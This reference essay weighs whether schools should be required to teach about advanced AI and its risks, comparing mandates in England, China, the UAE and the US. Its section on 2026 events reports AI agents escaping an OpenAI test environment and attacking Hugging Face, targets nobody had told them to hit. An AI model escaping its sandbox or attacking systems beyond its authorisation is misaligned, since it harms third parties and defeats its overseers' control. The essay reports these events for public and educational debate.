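# Should schools be required to teach about advanced AI and its risks? The arguments and their limits

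## What is proposed, and what would justify requiring it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things that otherwise take human thought. Since the early 2020s its most familiar products have been chatbots, programs that answer questions, write essays and produce computer code on request. Some schools use AI tools to teach other subjects, and some teach pupils about AI itself. The debate over what schools should be required to do concerns teaching about AI. Los Angeles and New York City, the two largest school districts in the United States, both limited pupils' use of AI tools in 2026 (Klein, 2026, *Headlines Warn of an AI Apocalypse. How Should Schools Respond?*). A district with such limits can still encourage classes to study how a chatbot works.

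Some governments already require schools to teach about AI in some form. The United Arab Emirates starts with children in their first year of school, according to an opinion article in The National, *The UAE wants to teach schoolchildren how to question AI* (2026), and England has drafted lessons on AI-generated content. In *Recurrent Depth*, an essay in a personal newsletter on AI and education, Bauschard (2026) complained that lessons stop at the use of the tools, and wanted pupils to learn how a society can investigate AI systems, keep them under control and judge them morally. Whether to require such lessons for every pupil, including the argument that advanced AI could do harm on a very large scale, is a separate question from whether every pupil should learn to use a chatbot sensibly.

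### Advanced AI, AI literacy and AI-risk education

Advanced AI means today's most capable general-purpose AI systems and the more capable ones their developers are trying to build. A general-purpose system can draft a contract, plan a journey and write a program, unlike one that only reads number plates. Journalists and companies often call the leading general-purpose systems "frontier models". Several companies say they are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field.

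AI literacy is the knowledge and skill needed to understand, use and judge AI systems in ordinary life, but researchers use the term more loosely. Gu and Ericson (2025) reviewed 124 studies in *AI Literacy in K-12 and Higher Education in the Wake of Generative AI* and found the term applied both to kindergarten children playing with social robots and to undergraduates practising how to phrase requests to ChatGPT. The most widely cited definition, by Long and Magerko, lists three abilities: evaluating AI critically, communicating and collaborating with it, and using it as a tool at home, online and at work. Even with this definition, Gu and Ericson found, researchers disagree about whether to emphasize technical understanding, practical use or criticism.

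AI-risk education means teaching about the large-scale harms advanced AI might cause, including through misuse or loss of human control, and about the dispute over those harms. A lesson that taught only that AI will destroy humanity, or only that this fear is nonsense, would be incomplete.

Two example lessons show how teaching AI literacy differs from teaching AI risk. In an AI literacy lesson, thirteen-year-olds ask a chatbot who built the oldest bridge in their town, then check the local museum's records to find out whether the answer was right. The teacher asks them what is wrong with the output, how they would change it and whether they could have relied on it unchecked. Brenda Stoesz, a researcher at the University of Manitoba, recommends questions like these in Global News' *U of W Collegiate rolls out mandatory AI literacy module for students*. In an AI-risk lesson, sixteen-year-olds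 discuss whether AI systems could escape human control, a question the lesson leaves open. They read a short account of an incident in which a company's test systems did something nobody had asked them to do, followed by the views of one expert who takes it as a warning and another who thinks the fear is overblown. They then work out which facts both experts accept and what evidence would change either one's mind.

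AI literacy and AI-risk education overlap. Gu and Ericson found a group of studies that treat AI as a social matter, and they found critical aims alongside the practical ones, so a thorough AI literacy course will already touch on bias, privacy and the environmental impact of computing. AI-risk education differs in the scale of the harm it covers and the kind of evidence for it, since much of it concerns systems that do not exist yet. Requiring children to study the possibility of human extinction therefore needs its own argument, because agreement that they should learn to check a chatbot's answer does not directly support it.

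### The large-scale risks that people claim

Warnings about advanced AI mostly concern misuse, loss of control and the concentration of power. Misuse means people using AI to do harm they otherwise could not, such as attacking computer networks or making biological weapons. Loss of control means an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend and they cannot stop it. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long argued this case, told TVW, Washington State's public affairs broadcaster, that developers are trying to build systems far smarter than all humans and do not know how to do so safely. Concentration of power means whoever owns the strongest systems gains lasting power over everyone else, for instance through surveillance or control of what people read. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, calls this the biggest danger and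 considers fears of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown. Some sceptics go further and argue that talk of doomsday draws attention from existing harms and helps large companies obtain rules that burden their smaller rivals. Experts' estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction range from negligible to more than one in ten.

### Why the question came up in 2026

These warnings are years old, but three events in the summer and autumn of 2026 brought them into the general news and then the education press.

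In July, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks of many steps by themselves) escaped a test environment at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the breach on 21 July as a security incident during a model evaluation, and published a technical report on 26 August. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the behaviour of AI systems, published an independently written analysis on the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) pointed out that they worked at OpenAI's request and examined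 only the events of 7 to 13 July. Nobody involved denies that the breach happened, but people disagree about how much it tells us about the future.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. Scripps News' *Gambling with our lives* reported his post on X, which said that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He knew the technology at first hand, having spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from enormous quantities of text. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported that he gave up his shares by leaving when he did, which makes a financial motive unlikely. But he had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors.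 He also told a television interviewer that present models carry no risk of extinction, and that he feared later systems able to improve themselves faster than people can supervise them.

Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the danger at more than 10% within a decade. Scripps News reported the figure as under 10%, but International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes his post, which says more than 10%. A teacher who relied on the Scripps report would have taught students the wrong figure.

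Four days after the resignation, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the Hugging Face agents had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. He conceded that the breach hurt no one and did little economic damage, but he worried that a more capable group of agents, straying just as far from its makers' intentions, could do catastrophic damage. He asked companies to take enough time to make their models safe and to let outside evaluators confirm it, but not to stop training them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Axios also reported Amodei's and Altman's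 calls (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). In November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, added that people could lose control of a superintelligence. Common Dreams, a campaigning news site, reported his warning and a reply from Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician, who pointed out that Wang had not offered to slow Meta down.

Justin Reich, who directs a laboratory on teaching at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Klein that the heads of AI companies are "not honest", look after themselves and predict the future badly. Other critics suspect that these executives issue warnings to advertise the strength of their products or to invite regulation that would keep competitors out. Such motives would not make a warning false, and they cannot explain Coxon's, but they are a good reason for a school not to give pupils a company's essay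 as though it were a textbook.

None of the three steps in Amodei's plan involves schools. He wants evaluators inside the companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination between governments. The link to education comes from his passing remark that society must have a say in how people use this technology, and from teachers who had to answer pupils' questions about the news. Klein found educators divided over how to answer them. Reich thought the harms AI already causes, such as faked images of classmates and breaches of pupils' privacy, gave schools plenty to discuss without speculation. Heidi Sipe, a school superintendent in Oregon, said the potential dangers would remain part of discussions suited to pupils' ages. Curricula also take longer to change than the news. England's new one, which the government put out for consultation in the Department for Education's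 *Education for all* (2026), will reach classrooms from September 2028, two years after Coxon resigned. Anything a ministry requires therefore has to be worth teaching after the 2026 news is old.

### Four degrees of compulsion

People who say that schools should be "required" to teach something may have quite different arrangements in mind.

The weakest proposal is to offer the content to some pupils, which leaves out those whose schools do not run the course. The University of Winnipeg Collegiate, a Canadian high school, runs an optional AI course for Grade 10 pupils, who are about fifteen. The English government has proposed something similar nationally. FE News' *New Vocational GCSEs in AI, Engineering and Healthcare lead first Curriculum Overhaul* lists data and AI among the likely subjects for new vocational GCSEs, the exams that English pupils usually sit at sixteen.

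A government can go further by creating an entitlement, which requires every school to offer the content but lets pupils decline it. Under the *National curriculum in England*, the arts, design and technology, the humanities and modern languages stop being compulsory at fourteen, but every pupil in a state-maintained school has a legal right to study a subject in each of those areas. The school must find a teacher and a place in the timetable even if only a few pupils want the subject.

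A further step is to require every pupil to attend. The Winnipeg school also does this on a small scale, with a two-hour AI literacy module that all pupils in Grades 9 and 10 take in social studies. England plans to do it with citizenship, which the Department for Education's *Major National Curriculum overhaul* (2026) would make compulsory from primary school. It matters who imposes the requirement, because families bound by one school's rule may be able to choose another school, while a national rule is much harder to escape.

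The strongest form of requirement adds an examination or formal assessment. English and mathematics have this status for most pupils in England, and the Department for Education now plans to have teachers assess every child's speaking at the end of primary school. Assessment makes schools take a subject seriously, because teachers spend time on what examiners ask about. It also means that pupils cannot keep their opinions private, as they could if they only attended lessons, because they have to write answers that someone else will mark. For this reason, the nineteenth-century English philosopher John Stuart Mill wanted examinations on disputed subjects to stick to facts.

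Here, compulsory content means content that every school must teach and every pupil must attend, unless an exemption is granted. An exemption can greatly weaken a rule. HEY Growth Hub's *The national curriculum*, a regional summary of the rules, notes that parents in England may withdraw their children from all or part of religious education. Schools must therefore teach a subject that families can refuse. Florida's state board of education has called for the reverse arrangement for AI tools in class, with families having to opt in before their children use them.

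### Why compulsion needs a justification

A requirement to teach about AI needs its own justification, even though most people do not ask for one for compulsory arithmetic. The extra burden on a child's liberty is small, because children already have to be in school and would otherwise be learning something else they did not choose. That burden would be a poor objection to a two-hour module. But the whole school day needs justifying, and a ministry has to do that subject by subject, because the reasons for requiring arithmetic do not support requiring any other lesson. Older pupils also have settled interests and perhaps convictions, and they lose something when a required course replaces one they would have chosen.

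Parents in most countries also have a large say in what their children read, believe and fear, and a required lesson overrides that for part of the day. One parent might think a ten-year-old is too young to hear that scientists disagree about whether humanity will survive. Another might think the whole subject is a fantasy spread by companies. The state may have good reasons to overrule either parent, but it has to give them.

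A timetable has a fixed number of hours, so every advocate of a new requirement is in effect proposing to cut time from something else, though few say what. Matt Wrack, who leads the English teachers' union NASUWT, welcomed a wider range of subjects in the 2026 reforms but asked "how on earth will schools find time to service them all", according to ITPro's *AI to become GCSE subject under national curriculum overhaul*.

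The most serious reason is that a government able to make every child attend a lesson can use it to make its own opinions look like common sense. A national curriculum reaches nearly every child, at an age when children know little that would help them resist what an adult in authority tells them. The danger grows when the government is a party to the dispute. Governments invest in AI, regulate it and compete with one another over it, and President Trump has stressed the importance of America's winning the AI race against China. A government that wrote or approved lessons about whether to slow that race would be teaching children about its own policy.

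Leaving a topic out also influences pupils, who will then hear about it from videos and chatbots. So advocates of a requirement should have to explain what the lesson is for and why it must be compulsory, but the burden of proof should not be impossible to meet.

### Five conditions for compulsory content

The tests below recur in the philosophy of education, but their grouping into five conditions is this reference's own. Content has to meet all five before a government may justly compel attendance. Content that fails one may still deserve a weaker status, such as an entitlement or a place in a shorter course. We can see what each condition demands by applying it to reading, which almost everyone agrees schools should require, and to compulsory religious instruction, meaning lessons that teach one faith as true to every pupil without exemption. Religious education as most English schools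 now practise it is different, since it teaches about several religions.

Compulsory content must at least serve an important interest, whether the pupil's own or one that citizens share. Reading meets this test because a child who cannot read is shut out of most other school subjects and later has trouble with contracts, medicine labels and ballot papers. A state could defend religious instruction on the ground that nothing matters more to a child than learning the true faith, but it would then be ruling on the truth of a religion, and families of another faith or none have no reason to accept that ruling. In England, QCA, then the government's curriculum agency, instead defended religious education as preparing children for adult life and employment, teaching respect for others and enabling children to combat prejudice. A Catholic, a Muslim and an atheist could all accept those aims, but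 the aims are so broad that they would support drama or team sport equally well. An advocate has to name an interest that people can recognise without accepting the disputed doctrine, and then show that this content in particular serves it.

Pupils must also have a need that would go unmet without the school. Children pick up speech from the people around them, but few learn to read without being taught, and homes differ greatly in how much they teach it. Families and congregations already give religious instruction to the children whose parents want it. Requiring it in school would add most for children whose parents have decided against it, and to say that those children have an unmet need assumes what the argument has to prove. Teaching about other people's religions meets this condition better, because few households do it. Even a vital subject can fail the condition if children learn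 it well elsewhere, so the advocate needs evidence of what pupils know before the lesson.

A requirement also needs a reason why offering the content is not enough, which is the condition advocates most often skip. The reason may be that pupils cannot yet judge what they would be giving up, or that refusing harms other people. Both reasons apply to reading. A six-year-old cannot weigh the value of literacy against the tedium of learning to read, the children most likely to decline a voluntary class tend to be those with the least help at home, and people who cannot read make worse colleagues and voters. Neither reason applies in the same way to religious instruction, because parents who refuse it usually know what they are refusing, and their refusal takes nothing from other children. England's rules follow this reasoning fairly closely, since schools must provide religious education at every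 stage but families may decline it. A believer may answer that the child has an interest in the faith which the parents have no right to block. That answer is consistent, but it again depends on the premise that the faith is true.

The benefit must also be worth the lesson time. Most local syllabuses in England recommend about 60 minutes of religious education a week for pupils aged five to seven and about 75 minutes for those aged seven to eleven, according to the *Research review series religious education*. Over school years of 38 weeks, that makes about 266 hours by the end of primary school. Reading takes many more hours, but they are easily justified because pupils use it in every later lesson and a simple test shows whether they have learned it. It is far harder to tell whether 266 hours of religious education have made a child more respectful, or whether the same hours of history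 or organised play would have done as well. The benefit should be compared with that of the next best use of the time, and judged by what ordinary teachers achieve with the materials they are given, which may be well short of what a gifted teacher achieves in a trial. A weekly lesson through secondary school would need to do far more good than the two-hour module in Winnipeg to be worth the time.

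Last, the content must be fair. Fair teaching presents settled matters as settled and disputed ones as disputed, gives the main reasons on each side of a dispute, and leaves pupils able and willing to weigh reasons against what they have been taught. Teaching that destroys this ability is indoctrination, even when the belief is true. Teaching children to read raises few problems of fairness, although people disagree about which books they should read. Compulsory religious instruction clearly fails this test, because it uses the authority of the state to bring every child to one answer on a question that has divided thoughtful adults throughout recorded history. Its defenders reply that leaving religion out is also unfair, because children then learn that religion is unimportant. This is a real point, but it supports teaching children about religions, not teaching them that one religion is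 true.

The name of a subject does not show how it will be taught. One school could spend an hour of religion teaching pupils to recite a creed, while another taught them to explain why their neighbours recite different ones, and both would satisfy a law that required only an hour of religion. Anyone judging whether compulsory content is fair therefore has to read the syllabus and the materials. England's 2026 consultation allows this for religious education, since the government published a draft curriculum and invited comments until 7 February 2027, well before any teacher has to use it.

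## What governments now require pupils to learn about AI

England published its draft curriculum on 30 November 2026, the same day China's Ministry of Education released a national framework for AI literacy. Both governments want every pupil to learn about AI from primary school. They bind schools in different ways and give different reasons. Neither named loss of control over advanced AI among the topics it announced.

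### England: a little now, more from 2028

English pupils have no separate AI course today. The Raspberry Pi Foundation, a computing education charity, says that everyone studies computing until 14 and may then choose to continue it for GCSE. Schools' duty to teach it formally lasts until 16, but Craig'n'Dave's *Curriculum and assessment review*, a summary by a company that sells computing resources, reports that only 10% of schools surveyed taught computing to all their pupils between 14 and 16. The subject's share of teaching time has also fallen, from 4% to 3% for pupils aged 11 to 14 and from 5% to 2% for those aged 14 to 16. In a week with 25 hours of lessons, 3% is 45 minutes, which AI would have to share with programming, data and the rest of the subject.

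The law has also not so far required academies to follow the national curriculum. These schools are state-funded but independent of local councils, and they make up most of England's secondary schools.

The clearest existing requirement to teach about AI is in health lessons. The government's guidance on relationships, sex and health education tells secondary schools to teach that chatbots can create a false sense of intimacy or give harmful advice. These risks affect individual pupils who confide in chatbots, and they do not depend on any forecast about future systems. The guidance took effect in September 2026 and binds academies too.

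The Department for Education's *The draft national curriculum in England* (2026) goes further. It spreads digital and media literacy across English, computing and citizenship, with new content for every stage from age 5 to 16, but does not make AI a separate subject. *영국, 5세부터 '가짜 뉴스' 판별법 가르친다*, a summary of the Guardian's coverage by the South Korean broadcaster SBS, describes what pupils learn at each age. The youngest look at different news sources in citizenship and make simple digital content in computing. From seven, pupils use search engines, check whether what they find is accurate, and learn how people can manipulate digital material to mislead others. In secondary school they judge whether AI-generated content is accurate or biased, study how social media algorithms affect behaviour, and practise protecting their data.

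In a written answer to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *ICT*, the government promised to include "essential AI content" in computing and to legislate so that academies must also teach the national curriculum. From September 2028, all schools will be expected to teach computing to pupils aged 14 to 16, according to *Back to school 2026* (2026), a notice to teachers from Teach Computing, the national support service for the subject.

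Financial education shows why the extension to academies matters. When it entered the secondary curriculum in 2014, the campaigner Martin Lewis thought the job was done. But academies did not have to follow the curriculum, other schools lacked time and materials, and he says only one pupil in three now remembers being taught the subject. AI teaching could fall short for the same reasons. Legislation would require academies to follow the curriculum, but it would not supply teachers or free lesson time.

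In the written answer, the government promised a consultation in summer 2026, but the Department for Education did not open it until the end of November. The department plans to publish the final text in summer 2027. A pupil who started secondary school in September 2026 will be entering Year 9, at about 13, when teachers first use the new curriculum. Pupils who were already 15 when they read about the Hugging Face breach will miss it because they will have taken their GCSEs by then.

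Exams will test AI mainly in optional subjects. The government will replace the computer science GCSE with a broader computing GCSE, which adds practical work with data and AI to programming. ITPro reports that revised GCSEs will arrive in phases from September 2029. The possible vocational GCSE in data and AI would also be optional. A school could therefore give the compulsory content little attention and concentrate on the pupils who will sit the exam, as many schools now do with computing after 14.

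### England's reasons, and the risks it names

Ministers mostly justify the changes as preparation for work and daily life. Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, told FE News that he wanted more emphasis on "practical skills from money to AI" and a route into work, training or study for every young person. The government appointed BCS, the professional body for information technology, to draft the computing curriculum. Julia Adamson, its director of education, argued in BCS's *New computing curriculum will teach AI awareness and digital literacy* that everyone needs these skills from an early age and that the country needs them to compete globally.

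The independent review that led to the reforms also had a civic aim, which was for pupils to become "well-informed and competent participants in a digital world", according to BCS's *Reformed school curriculum will feature AI media literacy*. The new citizenship lessons will cover democracy, rights and the law, and pupils will practise weighing evidence and discussing different viewpoints.

The Department for Education says pupils will learn about the opportunities and risks of new technologies. Its examples are misinformation, bias, and the way algorithms and AI-generated content shape what people see. Pupils may meet all of these harms online. But they all concern the information that reaches pupils, so a school could teach the whole list without mentioning that some researchers fear people could lose control of AI systems.

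FE News lists climate change, a large and politically disputed problem, among the material England's government is putting into citizenship, along with financial literacy. The list does not include advanced AI. Citizenship teachers could still discuss advanced AI in the lessons on evidence and disagreement, within the law that forbids partisan teaching, but a teacher who left it out would meet the requirement as the government has described it.

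Timing may explain part of the omission, since the review reported in November 2025, eight months before the Hugging Face breach, and BCS began drafting from the review's conclusions. The government has less of an excuse, because it published its proposals after the breach, the resignation of Jacob Coxon and Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. While the consultation is open, anyone who thinks the subject belongs in the curriculum can ask for it to be included.

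### China: assessment without a fixed number of hours

China's ministry has described what pupils should be able to do and left local authorities to arrange the teaching. Global Times (2026), a newspaper in the Communist Party's People's Daily group, reported that the framework contains 12 indicators of AI literacy in four areas: values, knowledge, skills and thinking. Primary pupils explore AI through hands-on activities, junior high pupils focus on understanding and applying it, and senior high pupils focus on combining it with other learning and on innovation.

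The national framework, as Global Times describes it, sets no lesson hours, but some local authorities had already set their own. Beijing's education commission told the city's primary and secondary schools to provide at least eight class periods a year from autumn 2025, either as a separate course or within subjects such as science and information technology. Periods last 40 to 45 minutes, so a school that provides the minimum teaches at most six hours a year, about a sixth of what most English syllabuses recommend for religious education at age six. Over twelve years of school, the minimum adds up to 96 periods.

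Assessment may have more effect than teaching hours. The ministry told local authorities to include AI literacy in their assessments of education quality, which judge schools and districts, and in the comprehensive evaluations that record a pupil's development alongside exam marks. A head teacher whose school is judged on AI literacy has a reason to make time for it even if no hours are specified. This brings China close to the strongest form of compulsion, although it has not announced a national examination in AI.

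The ministry's first reason is national development. An official from its Department of Basic Education said the framework would help develop innovative talent and make China a leading country in education, science and technology sooner, and hoped it would raise the international influence of Chinese schooling. A more modest reason was that teachers lacked clear goals and guidance, a common complaint in other countries too.

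The official discussed risk in broader terms than the English announcement did. Global Times reported that risk prevention runs through every part of the framework, and that pupils should pay attention to AI's "dual impact", meaning its benefits and its potential challenges. The only specific danger in the report is the misuse and abuse of AI technologies, which local authorities must monitor and prevent. This fits the ministry's 2025 guidelines, which barred primary pupils from using open-ended content generators on their own. "Potential challenges" could cover loss of control, and the framework's full text may be more specific than the newspaper's account. But going by the published description, a school could meet the framework by teaching pupils to use AI responsibly, without ever asking whether people will be able to control it.

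### The United Arab Emirates and the United States

The United Arab Emirates began teaching AI in state schools in the 2025–26 school year, from kindergarten to the final grade. The course covers seven areas: basic concepts, data and algorithms, use of software, ethical awareness, real-world applications, project design, and policies and community engagement. Schools teach it within an existing subject called Computing, Creative Design and Innovation, so it takes no hours from other subjects, but it does displace some of that subject's other content.

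Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister, announced the course as preparation for a future unlike the present. He said children would learn about AI's data, algorithms, uses and risks, but did not say which risks. One whole area of the course covers policies, so it has a more obvious place than England's media literacy teaching for discussing how governments should control AI. It is less clear whether teachers may present the government's own enthusiasm for AI as open to dispute.

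The United States has no comparable national requirement, and federal law bars the Department of Education from dictating what schools teach. President Trump's April 2025 executive order on AI education therefore relies on encouragement. It set up a White House task force and a national student competition, told departments to favour AI in grants for teacher training, and sought partnerships with AI companies and others to produce teaching materials. Its stated aim is to keep the country ahead in AI by giving young people the skills to use and build it.

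States can require more, but their laws about AI in schools often concern its use. Ohio required every school district to adopt a policy on AI use by July 2026. Such a policy might set out when pupils may use a chatbot for homework, and a district could comply without teaching anyone how the chatbot works. California came closer to a teaching requirement in 2024, with a law on AI literacy that covers AI's limitations, implications and ethics as well as its uses. The law requires a state commission to consider adding AI literacy when it next revises the curriculum frameworks for mathematics, science and history–social science. California's frameworks guide districts and publishers but don't bind them, so even a revised framework would not guarantee that a particular child received a lesson.

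### The international framework and PISA

The European Commission and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, have an AI literacy framework that governments can use as a model. The framework is not binding, unlike the European Union's requirement that employers see that their staff understand the AI they use. Its May 2025 draft sets out 22 competences for primary and secondary pupils under four headings: engaging with AI, creating with AI, managing AI and designing AI.

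In the draft, "managing AI" means deciding which parts of a task to give to an AI system and checking the results. A pupil who asks a chatbot to outline an essay and then rejects half the outline is managing AI in this sense. This skill is worth learning, but a class could become very good at it without hearing about loss of control, including the worry that future systems may resist supervision.

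The OECD can put pressure on governments through its Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which tests fifteen-year-olds. The 2029 round will include a test of media and AI literacy, in which pupils work with simulated websites, social media and AI tools. PISA does not compel anyone to learn anything, since it tests only a sample of pupils and gives no individual grades. But it publishes comparisons between countries, and ministers who disliked their country's position have changed curricula in response. If pupils score well by checking sources and judging AI output, governments will have most reason to require those skills.

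### How far the mandates reach

| Place | Who must learn about AI | Time | Assessment | Main reasons given | Risks named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England, now | Secondary pupils, in health education | Not fixed | No national exam | Safety and health | False intimacy and harmful advice from chatbots |
| England, from September 2028 | Pupils aged 5 to 16 in all state-funded schools | Not fixed for AI | Mainly in GCSEs that pupils choose | Work, daily life, citizenship | Misinformation, bias, influence of algorithms |
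| China | Primary and secondary pupils | No national figure reported; at least 8 periods a year in Beijing | Part of school and pupil evaluations | Talent and national development | Misuse and abuse; unspecified "potential challenges" |
| United Arab Emirates | Kindergarten to final grade, from 2025–26 in state schools | Within an existing subject | Not specified in the announcement | Preparation for the future | "Risks", unspecified |
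| United States | No national requirement | Up to states and districts | Up to states and districts | Leadership in AI, skills | California's law: limitations and ethics |
| European Commission and OECD | Nobody; a voluntary framework | None | PISA sample test in 2029 | Preparing pupils to live and work with AI | Mainly errors, bias and misuse |

Governments have begun to require AI literacy, but by their own descriptions, none of these mandates requires teaching about AI risk. Several allow it: an English citizenship class or an Emirati lesson on AI policy could already cover the subject, and the phrase "dual impact" in China's mandate is vague enough to include it. But optional teaching reaches only pupils whose teachers have the confidence and time for it, and the same vagueness would let a school spend that time on the benefits instead.

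The reasons governments give also don't settle whether they should add lessons on the risks of advanced AI. A minister who requires AI lessons to help school-leavers find work has no particular reason to include human extinction, since employers are unlikely to require knowledge of it. Online safety is a reason to teach about deepfakes and chatbots, which pupils already encounter. Citizenship is the only stated reason that could extend to the control of advanced AI, because it concerns collective decisions, and it is prominent only in England's account.

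## The child's claim to be taught

Governments mostly want AI lessons for jobs and growth. Pupils may also have a claim to these lessons that would hold even if the lessons did nothing for the economy. Children have an interest in understanding what will shape their lives, and AI will be part of that. Many will not learn about it at home. The state owes every child an education that serves such interests, whatever the parents know or can afford, so schools must teach about AI.

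Each of these steps needs more support than it usually gets. Tax law, medicine and the housing market will also shape children's lives, and no timetable has room for them all, so an advocate has to show that AI matters more than most competing topics. The claim about homes is probably true of how AI systems work and who controls them, but less true of how to use a chatbot, which many teenagers work out on their own. It is easy to accept that the state has a duty to educate children, but harder to establish that it has a duty to teach them one particular topic. The conclusion also leaves open whether every pupil must attend the lesson or schools must only offer it.

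### The case for compulsory AI ethics

*AI ethics should be mandatory for schoolchildren* (Dabbagh et al., 2024) makes the argument most fully. It proposes that schools start in the primary years and teach technical skills together with ethics, meaning questions of privacy, bias, justice and whether anyone can justify what a system does. Its aims for young children are modest. They should learn that privacy is a right, that other people have it too, and that a picture or a text may come from a machine. The paper suggests teaching much of this within existing subjects. A mathematics class might discuss the ethics of using data, and a social studies class might look at deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos.

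Dabbagh et al. argue partly by comparison with science, which schools make every pupil study in part because adults need it to understand their society and make informed decisions. They think the same is true of AI, and add that many schools already require first aid, physical education and work experience, which they consider no more useful than learning about AI. But science has a further claim to compulsory hours because each year builds on the one before, so a pupil who misses three years of chemistry cannot easily catch up. An adult with some mathematics and computing can learn the basics of AI in a few weeks. The comparison is therefore a better reason to teach AI within science, mathematics and computing than to make it a separate subject, and much of what Dabbagh et al. propose would teach it within those subjects.

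Science lessons provide a precedent for teaching about dangers that pupils cannot escape by themselves, since pupils in England learn about climate change and antibiotic resistance. Both harms, however, are already under way, and scientists agree about how they happen. Neither is true of a permanent loss of control over advanced AI. On this precedent, a teacher could explain the Hugging Face breach as a documented event but could not present human extinction from AI as a scientific finding.

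The comparison with sex and drug education is more important to the argument. Good sex education covers relationships as well as biology, and Dabbagh et al. think children now need similar help with their dealings with machines, which often begin before secondary school. Drug education teaches that a substance can heal when used properly but can also lead to addiction. AI can likewise extend a person's abilities, or weaken her curiosity and critical thinking if she relies on it too much. Dabbagh et al. admit that many sex and drug programmes have been ineffective, and they blame political opposition and a lack of rigorous evaluation. Even so, the comparison shows that a state may sometimes require lessons about pupils' private behaviour in order to protect them.

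Supporters of a requirement argue that it would be fairer to poorer children. If state schools do not teach about AI, the children who miss out will be those whose parents cannot teach them, mostly children who are already disadvantaged. They will then struggle to enter careers that require some skill with AI, and the people who build AI systems will come from a narrow part of society. Writers on education call the gap between richer and poorer families in access to technology and skill in using it the digital divide.

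At Parliament Hill School, a state girls' school in north London where 35% of pupils are eligible for free meals, pupils trained AI models to tell objects apart and tested how well AI could distinguish voices. *Education in the age of AI* (2025), the Royal Society's summary of what speakers told a roundtable, presents the programme as a success that spread from a pupils' leadership project to the whole school. The project drew on a parent volunteer. A school without such a volunteer would have to find the expertise elsewhere, and if it could not, it would probably do nothing.

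An optional course would probably miss many poorer children, for the same reason that a voluntary reading class would. It might also miss many girls, since the Royal Society's speakers noted that computing is the science and technology subject least popular with girls. A requirement would at least reach every pupil, but it would not make the lessons equally good, because schools in poor areas may find it harder to recruit specialist teachers.

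The fairness argument is also much stronger for AI literacy than for AI-risk education. Knowing how to use and check AI tools gives a child an advantage in exams and job applications, so it matters who has that knowledge. Knowing why some researchers fear losing control of AI improves job prospects only for the few who go on to work on the problem. Families of every income probably know little about it, which is evidence of an unmet need but not of a divide between rich and poor.

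### What the human-rights texts require

Dabbagh et al. also appeal to human rights, and the documents they cite ask for different things.

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 25 (2021) on children's rights* is the most specific about schools. The committee's independent experts monitor the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which every UN member except the United States has ratified. The committee wants states to ensure that "digital literacy is taught in schools, as part of basic education curricula", from preschool through every school year, and to judge the teaching by its results. Pupils should learn to use digital tools safely, find trustworthy sources, recognise misinformation and protect their personal data. The committee counts AI as part of the digital environment, so this recommendation covers AI literacy.

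The committee is vaguer about the wider effects of technology. It says it is "of increasing importance" that children understand business practices, automated processing, surveillance and the "possible negative effects of digitalization on societies". That description easily covers a lesson on how AI might concentrate power, and could be stretched to cover one on loss of control. The committee asks states to include digital literacy in the curriculum, but it does not ask this for these topics.

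General comments interpret a treaty and do not bind states as the treaty does. The committee influences states mainly by regularly reviewing each country's record, and *The impact of General comment No. 25 in the UNCRC review process* (Ringmar Sylwander and Livingstone, 2025) examines how those reviews have taken up the comment. Article 28 of the Convention requires states to make primary education compulsory, but they need only make secondary education available and accessible to every child. A government may require attendance at secondary school, as most do, but the treaty does not oblige it to.

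The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights monitors a different treaty, and in 2020 it published a general comment on science. Mancisidor, who was a member of the committee, describes the comment as "authoritative guidance" in *A Very Short Introduction to General Comment No. 25*. According to Dabbagh et al., the comment's core obligations include giving everyone, children included, a foundational education that extends to new applications such as AI. The committee's wording is narrower and requires states to ensure access to the basic education and skills that people need to understand and apply scientific knowledge. The comment mentions AI only later, where it asks governments to prevent discrimination by automated systems, regulate the ownership of data, and offer training to workers whose jobs disappear. Extending the obligation to AI lessons is a reasonable inference, since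 an adult who understands nothing about AI will find much of modern science hard to follow. But the comment does not state it, and its word "access" describes an entitlement to education.

The same committee comes closest to large-scale risk when it discusses technologies whose dangers scientists have not settled. It argues that the risks of these technologies should be made public so that society can decide whether to accept them. That is a duty to inform the whole population, and schools are one of several ways to carry it out.

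UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, adopted in 2021, calls on governments to give the public "adequate AI literacy education" in every country and at every level, to empower people and narrow digital divides. It also advises teaching the skills that AI education depends on, such as reading, numeracy, coding and critical thinking. It is the only one of the three documents that explicitly calls for AI education, but it is not binding. A government could follow all of its advice on education by offering good optional courses.

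### The right to an open future

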